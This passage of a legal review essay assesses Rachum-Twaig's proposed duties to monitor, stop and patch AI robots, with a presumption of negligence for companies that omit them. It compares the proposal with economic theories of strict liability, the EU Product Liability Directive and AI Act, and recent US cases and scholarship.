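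Rachum-Twaig does not explain whether or how a defendant could rebut the presumption. He writes in one place that neglecting the duties "will trigger liability", which sounds automatic, but defendants can usually rebut a presumption. The maker of a surgical robot, for example, might argue that an emergency stop would be more dangerous than none because the robot could freeze in the middle of an operation. Rachum-Twaig accepts that an emergency stop will not always be possible, but does not say whether evidence that one would be dangerous would be a defense.

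He also doesn't say whether neglecting the duty must have caused the harm. Suppose a monitor would not have flagged the grandmother's case, because the robot locks the same door every night. In an ordinary negligence case, the company would not be liable for leaving the monitor out, since including it would have made no difference. One could argue for presuming causation as well, because without a monitor the victim has no records to prove what one would have detected. A court could then let the company show that the harm would have happened anyway.

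Presuming negligence does not expand the types of harm that courts compensate. The grandmother can claim for her hospital bill because she suffered a physical injury. If the robot had only locked her in for an hour, she might get nothing, since false imprisonment normally requires intent to confine. A user whose assistant gives away financial information would still need a court willing to compensate for lost privacy or money.

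Rachum-Twaig leaves the full theoretical justification to later work, which does not seem to have appeared. His profile at his law firm, FBC (*Omri Rachum-Twaig, Dr*), lists no such work, but its publication list seems to stop in 2020. Rachum-Twaig and Perl's *Human Liability in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) has a narrower subject and does not present its proposal as the missing justification.

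### The economic case for strict liability

Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out the standard economic comparison between strict liability and negligence. Let x be the amount an injurer spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of care, and h the harm. The goal is to minimize

x + p(x) × h

The table below uses invented numbers for a robot that could cause a $500,000 injury each time it does a job.

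| Spending on care | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1 in 5,000 | $100 | $100 |
| $40 | 1 in 20,000 | $25 | $65 |
| $90 | 1 in 50,000 | $10 | $100 |

The best choice is to spend $40. Under strict liability, the company pays for both care and accidents, so it spends $40 in its own interest, and the court only has to measure the harm. Under negligence, the company will also spend $40 if that is the legal standard, but the court has to work out the standard and check whether the company met it. Rachum-Twaig's main objection to negligence is that courts cannot make these judgments for robots. Shavell's analysis treats that as a reason to prefer strict liability.

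The advantage is smaller when victims can also prevent accidents. The usual form of strict liability then excuses the company if the victim was careless, so the court still has to decide how careful the victim should have been.

Strict liability also affects how often a company uses its robots. Suppose a job is worth $50 to the company but costs $65 in total, with $40 for care and $25 in expected harm. Under negligence the company will do the job because it pays only for the care, but under strict liability it will not, because it must also pay for the harm. Rachum-Twaig has the opposite worry, that strictly liable designers will do too little because they lack information. This could happen if they overestimate the danger, but if they underestimate it, they will do too much.

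Strict liability may also encourage companies to find out what the risks are. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, studied injurers who do not know how dangerous their activity is but can learn. According to Bajtelsmit and Thistle's summary, strict liability gives injurers the right incentive to learn, while the effect of negligence depends on the details of the rule. Rachum-Twaig replies that with AI-based robots, this information may be technologically impossible to obtain. If so, strict liability cannot help companies learn the risks.

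But his own monitoring duty weakens this reply. The duty makes sense only if designers and operators can learn something useful by watching their robots. He suggests that monitoring might leave them better placed than victims to assess the risks, which would support strict liability. A strictly liable company would have a reason to install a monitor without any special duty, if the monitor cost less than the harm it prevented. The reply is more convincing for new robots, because a designer has no monitoring data before the first ones go into use, and information that arrives after an accident comes too late to prevent it.

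A better argument for making monitoring compulsory comes from insurance. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that people who dislike risk may prefer to stay ignorant when they can insure themselves. They can buy insurance at an average price if they don't investigate, but if they do, they may find that their activity is dangerous and that insurance will cost them more. Strict liability may therefore give them too little reason to learn. A company that behaved this way might not monitor its robots unless the law required it, but the law could require monitoring and still hold the company strictly liable.

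### Combining negligence with strict liability

Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, propose a rule they call manufacturer residual liability. Operators and victims bear the losses caused by their own negligence, and the manufacturer pays for accidents where neither was negligent, even if the robot had no defect. The rule applies to robots that a human operator has some control over. For fully autonomous robots, the manufacturer is strictly liable, with a defense if the victim was negligent.

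They chose the manufacturer because a court can tell whether an operator ignored an alert or skipped maintenance, but not whether a manufacturer did enough safety research. In their model, the manufacturer chooses its research spending r to minimize

r + A/r

where A/r is the expected loss from accidents, and A depends on how much people use the robot, how careful they are, and how much harm an accident does. Suppose that A is 100, with spending and losses in millions of dollars. If the manufacturer spends $5 million, expected losses are $20 million and the total is $25 million. If it spends $10 million, losses fall to $10 million and the total to $20 million. At $20 million of research, losses are only $5 million, but the total is back up to $25 million. A manufacturer that has to pay for the accidents will choose $10 million, which is also best for society.

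Guerra and colleagues expect manufacturers to pass on the cost of accidents by charging operators according to how much they use a robot, which would discourage overuse. They acknowledge that this does not work for victims who have no contract with anyone involved, such as pedestrians. They also expect manufacturers to install black boxes and decision logs, because a manufacturer can avoid paying by proving that the operator was negligent. This would produce some of the records Rachum-Twaig wants without a legal duty to keep them. But manufacturers would have less reason to record their own mistakes, so a monitoring duty could still help.

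In the security-robot example, the two proposals differ most when nobody was careless. The grandmother would bear the loss under Rachum-Twaig's rule, while the manufacturer would compensate her under the rule Guerra and colleagues propose. They note that no legal system uses their rule, so its effects remain theoretical.

The model also assumes that more research makes accidents less costly, which Rachum-Twaig doubts because he thinks the risks may be unknowable. If research achieved nothing, making the manufacturer pay would compensate victims but would not lead to safer designs. But his proposed duty to patch robots depends on a similar assumption, that designers can learn from what goes wrong and fix at least some of it.

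## How later law and scholarship treated monitoring, shutdown and update duties

Since 2020 the European Union has adopted rules on monitoring, shutdown and updates that look much like Rachum-Twaig's three duties. It has combined them with strict liability for defective products, whereas Rachum-Twaig would excuse companies that comply from products liability. EU legislation does not cite scholarship, so the similarity is not evidence that legislators read the article.

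### How other writers have used the article

Legal writers have mostly cited the article for its account of the problem. In *Nature, Nurture, or Neither?*, a comment in the *George Mason Law Review*, Shrestha cites it as an example of scholars' interest in who is responsible for harm involving AI, then criticizes these scholars for often discussing all machines with AI software as one group. This criticism is a little unfair to Rachum-Twaig, who limits the proposal to unforeseeable or unexplainable robots.

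Shrestha similarly distinguishes "automated" AI, which performs tasks that people programmed in advance, from "autonomous" AI, which acts on its own judgment and learns from its surroundings. Ordinary tort law would govern the first. For the second, a court would ask whether the harm came from the machine's own judgment, and then weigh whether the manufacturer or the user had more influence on it. The court could hold either, both or neither liable. This approach deals with a user who has taught a robot bad habits more directly than Rachum-Twaig's does. But a manufacturer could not know before an accident how a court would weigh its influence, whereas Rachum-Twaig's duties would at least specify what it had to install.

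Abungu cites Rachum-Twaig for the view that developers cannot know which precautions would be enough, but proposes a different remedy. *A risk-based approach to assessing liability risk for AI-driven harms* (2024), which deals with EU law, lists the article among its references, alongside work on vicarious liability and clinical AI. The proposal itself has found little support in these works, since Shrestha and Abungu each recommend something other than the three duties.

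### Strict liability in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law. It applies to products that companies place on the market after December 8, 2026 (the original text gave December 9, which the EU corrected in May 2026), while the 1985 law continues to govern older products.

Under the directive, an injured person can claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving carelessness. The product must be defective, meaning it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Software counts as a product. To remove doubt, the directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its binding articles, add that this includes AI systems that customers use through the cloud. Rachum-Twaig had expected robots offered as online services to escape products liability,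 but that gap is now largely closed in Europe. Information is still not a product, so the reader of the mushroom encyclopedia that Calo discusses would have no claim under the directive either.

The directive also takes a different view from Rachum-Twaig, who argued that a plaintiff can hardly call unexpected behavior a defect when it is part of what the buyer wanted. Under the directive's recitals, a manufacturer that gives a product "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable when that behavior causes harm. The binding text is milder and requires courts to consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety.

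Foreseeability returns as a defense, because a manufacturer avoids liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The defense seems to fit Rachum-Twaig's robots, but a lot depends on what counts as the defect. Perhaps no one could have discovered beforehand that one robot would decide to lock one particular door, but testing might well have revealed a tendency to mistake residents for burglars. Rachum-Twaig found the same problem of description in proximate cause, though here the manufacturer has the burden of proof. Member states may keep existing laws that exclude the defense, or exclude it for particular kinds of product.

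The EU's rules on updates come closest to Rachum-Twaig's duty to patch. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. It loses that defense if the cause was software within its control, or a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe. A manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates. Rachum-Twaig similarly suggested in 2020 that a company that monitors a robot might have enough control over it to be vicariously liable for what it does, though that argument relies on an analogy with employees that the EU rule doesn't require.

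If continued learning substantially changes a robot, the directive treats the robot as if the manufacturer had put it on the market at the time of the change. This restarts the ten-year period after which a victim's right to compensation normally expires.

Victims also get help with proof. A court presumes that a product is defective in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence that it was required to disclose.
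- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.
- An obvious malfunction caused the harm during ordinary use.
- Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the victim shows that a defect is likely.

The recitals give machine learning as an example of such complexity. They also apply the second presumption to products that lack legally required logging equipment, which is fairly close to presuming negligence when a designer omits a monitor. The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions, whereas Rachum-Twaig left open whether his rule would allow rebuttal.

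Rachum-Twaig's proposal and the European Union's directive differ most when a company has done everything right. If the security robot locks in the grandmother although nobody was careless, she bears the loss under the proposal. Under the directive she can still sue the manufacturer, and locking a resident in may well count as an obvious malfunction. Compliance with safety law is a defense only if the legal requirement itself made the product defective. Having a monitor and a stop button would not by itself free the manufacturer from liability, though both might help it argue that the robot was as safe as people could expect.

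How strict this liability is in practice depends on how courts define a defect. Hacker (2023), in *The European AI Liability Directives*, examined the original 2022 proposal and argued that the contrast between its "supposedly strict" liability and fault liability was fictional. The final text still requires a defect, so the criticism has some merit. Hacker would impose truly strict liability for high-risk systems that should never cause harm, such as autonomous vehicles and medical AI. For legal certainty, Hacker would also add safe harbors, with numerical limits where possible. A limit on how many dangerous errors a monitor may miss, for example, would supply some of the detail that Rachum-Twaig's duties lack.

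The directive makes fewer parties liable, and for fewer harms, than Rachum-Twaig had in mind. It compensates for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not for invasions of privacy or financial loss on their own. A user whose assistant leaks medical records would have to rely on data protection law or some other claim. A spa that only uses another company's robot masseuses is not liable under the directive. But a victim whose robot came from outside the EU can claim from its importer or the manufacturer's authorized representative. Rachum-Twaig thought no-fault insurance would fail because robots cross borders so easily, and this rule is one way for a single market to give victims a defendant within its borders.

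### Monitoring and stop buttons in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems before they cause harm. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to notice anomalies and unexpected performance, override the system's output, and halt it safely with a "stop" button or something similar. Under Article 72, the provider must also collect and analyze performance data throughout the system's life. A provider that finds a problem may have to correct, disable or recall the system. These rules cover all three of Rachum-Twaig's duties, and like him, the legislators divided the work between the companies that make a system and those that use it.

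These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities that companies needed were late. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, a report on the deal behind the regulation, the duties will start on December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses such as employment, education and critical infrastructure. They will start on August 2, 2028 for AI used as a safety component in products already covered by EU safety law.

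The omnibus also loosened the monitoring rules slightly. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, providers must still have a monitoring system and a plan for it, but the European Commission no longer has to prescribe a binding template for the plan. It will instead issue guidance by September 2, 2027. The delay illustrates a practical problem for Rachum-Twaig's proposal, because engineers and officials need much longer to agree on what good monitoring is than legislators need to require it.

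The AI Act does not itself give victims a right to damages. But once its duties apply, breaking one may lead a court to presume a defect under the Product Liability Directive, if the duty was meant to prevent the harm that occurred. An injured person could then rely on the lack of a stop button, much as Rachum-Twaig imagined. This connection is limited because many household robots and personal assistants may not count as high-risk.

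### The liability directive that the Commission withdrew

A third European measure, the AI Liability Directive that the Commission proposed in 2022 for fault-based claims, would have been closer to the article. Hacker points out that victims could have used it against professional users and consumers as well as manufacturers, and potentially for financial loss and violations of fundamental rights. These are roughly the defendants and harms that interested Rachum-Twaig.

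The proposal's main tool was a presumption about causation. If a victim showed that a defendant had breached a duty of care and that the breach had probably influenced what the AI did, the court could presume that influence. For high-risk systems, the relevant breaches included designing a system that people could not oversee effectively and failing to correct or recall a faulty one. Rachum-Twaig's presumption covers carelessness but not causation, so the two presumptions would have complemented each other fairly well.

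The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, attributes the withdrawal to the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. Members of the European Parliament argued about the decision again in October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called it "a big mistake", and the center-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already provided a full rulebook. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wanted a new liability law to cover AI testing and development too.

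Recent incidents with AI agents have drawn attention to testing. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, describes a debate over who should be responsible when systems cause harm before their commercial release. The Product Liability Directive fits such cases poorly because it applies to products that a company has placed on the market or put into service. A duty to monitor could apply earlier, although Rachum-Twaig wrote mainly about robots that customers were already using.

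### American courts, products and standards

In the United States, the best-known ruling on whether AI is a product came from a federal court in Florida in May 2025. Megan Garcia had sued Character Technologies, the company behind the Character.AI chatbot app, after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to its chatbots, killed himself. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the app was a service and not a product.

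In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the court let most of the claims go forward, including those for products liability. It treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as a failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in its conversations. This distinction resembles the one the EU draws between software and information. It may be hard to maintain for a chatbot, because most of what a chatbot does is produce words.

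The court was ruling on motions to dismiss, so it assumed that Garcia's factual allegations were true and did not decide whether the app was defective or had caused the death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any trial. The decision is useful to later plaintiffs but does not bind other courts. It weakens Rachum-Twaig's prediction that AI services would fall outside products liability, and it gives companies more reason to want his safe harbor, because they would face more liability without it.

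Companies would probably need a statute to get that protection. In *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, Hurwitz and Lu (2026) surveyed reported cases about technologies from railroads to digital platforms. They found that courts almost never treat compliance with a technical standard as conclusive and rarely impose liability for a violation alone. Courts ask what a party wants the standard to prove, whether it addresses the risk at issue, and whether it reflects what people knew at the time.

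Part of the reason is *The T. J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about tugboats that had no working radios and lost their barges in a storm. Few tug owners supplied radios, but Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry can lag behind what is reasonable. Following common practice may show that a company was careful, but a court can still find that the whole industry should have done more.

Another weakness of AI standards is that they are being written before engineers have settled on methods or had many accidents to learn from, whereas standards for older technologies usually came after years of accidents and engineering experience. Hurwitz and Lu therefore expect courts to treat AI standards as evidence rather than as safe harbors, for example to support an expert's testimony or to show that a precaution was feasible. Their sample of cases is fairly small and excludes unreported decisions, but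 the pattern fits long-standing tort doctrine.

If a court had only an industry standard to go on, neither half of Rachum-Twaig's rule would apply. Leaving out a monitor would be evidence of negligence but would not create a presumption of it, and installing one would not end a products liability claim. A legislature could change both results. Courts already treat violations of some safety statutes as negligence in themselves, and Hurwitz and Lu accept that courts will defer to a standard when legislation expressly tells them to.

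Under an early version of California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, private organizations would have certified AI models, and developers with a certificate would have had a defense against claims for personal injury or property damage. This would have protected companies more than Rachum-Twaig's quasi-safe harbor, which leaves ordinary negligence claims open. The bill would also have let the certifiers decide what the standards required.

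### Malfunctions and different rules for different harms

Ramakrishnan also builds on negligence, which most writers on AI liability have rejected, but starts from what the machine did, whereas Rachum-Twaig's presumption depends on a missing safeguard. If a model does something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, or clearly falls short of the safety people can legitimately expect, Ramakrishnan would let the victim's case reach a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. The jury could still find for the developer.

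The two rules differ in the case of the robot that locks in the grandmother. Deliberately locking someone up would be false imprisonment if a person did it, so under Ramakrishnan's rule a jury could hear her case even if the designer had installed every safeguard. Ramakrishnan's wider duty of care could also help the user of an indiscreet assistant, whom none of the three duties helps.

Ramakrishnan is pessimistic about what liability can do by itself, because the threat of lawsuits may discourage developers from investigating their models and disclosing what they find, even though society depends on them to do so. This is a problem for a monitoring duty, since Rachum-Twaig expects the records to help victims prove negligence. A company that complies protects itself from one kind of claim while collecting evidence for another, so it might well choose a monitor that records as little as the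 law allows. Ramakrishnan concludes that government bodies or neutral experts should check how developers investigate risks, which would also make it harder for companies to get away with minimal monitoring.

Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), are more optimistic about existing law. They argue that the "black box" problem, the difficulty of seeing how an AI reached a decision, matters less than many scholars think, because courts can ask whether the company behaved reasonably or whether the design was defective without reconstructing the machine's reasoning. This is a good answer to Rachum-Twaig's argument about unexplainable robots. It is less complete for unforeseeable ones, because reasonableness still depends partly on what the company could have anticipated.

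They find it harder to choose between one rule for all AI and several. They favor several, with negligence, products liability, strict liability or special legislation governing different uses and harms. Rachum-Twaig's proposal does this only in part, since it applies the same three duties to nearly every robot that is hard to fit within current doctrine. A stop button is useful on a robot masseuse, but it does little for someone whose AI assistant has already sent their medical records to others. Limits on what the assistant may send would probably help more.

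### Drivers as supervisors

In 2025, Rachum-Twaig returned to the subject with Gadi Perl, writing about "Level 3" cars, which drive themselves under limited conditions but need a human to take over when necessary. That driver may be tired, rely too much on the system, or not know what is happening on the road. Rachum-Twaig and Perl propose a new legal role of "supervisor", in which the driver's liability would depend on whether the car had provided adequate alerts and data about the road and its own condition.

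Suppose a car is approaching a closed lane, and its driver needs six seconds to look up, understand the situation and steer. If the car sounds an alert ten seconds before reaching the barrier, the driver can reasonably be expected to react in time, but with only two seconds' warning, the driver has almost no chance. A court might also excuse the driver in the second case under ordinary negligence law, but the proposal would make the quality of the warning a condition of liability from the start.

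Much as under the 2020 monitoring duty, people become responsible once they have the information they need to prevent an accident. The later proposal applies this principle to a person whom companies might otherwise blame for their machine's failure. As with the earlier duty, a similar question remains open, since a court or regulator still has to decide what makes an alert adequate.

The later article is more cautious about no-fault insurance, which Rachum-Twaig had been willing to consider for autonomous cars. Rachum-Twaig and Perl think insurers would struggle to decide what no-fault policies for semi-autonomous cars should cover and how much to charge for them.

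If the law excuses a driver whom the car alerted too late, a pedestrian hit by the car needs a claim against the manufacturer to be compensated. The 2020 duties could provide one, since a car that fails to warn its driver in time arguably lacks proper monitoring.
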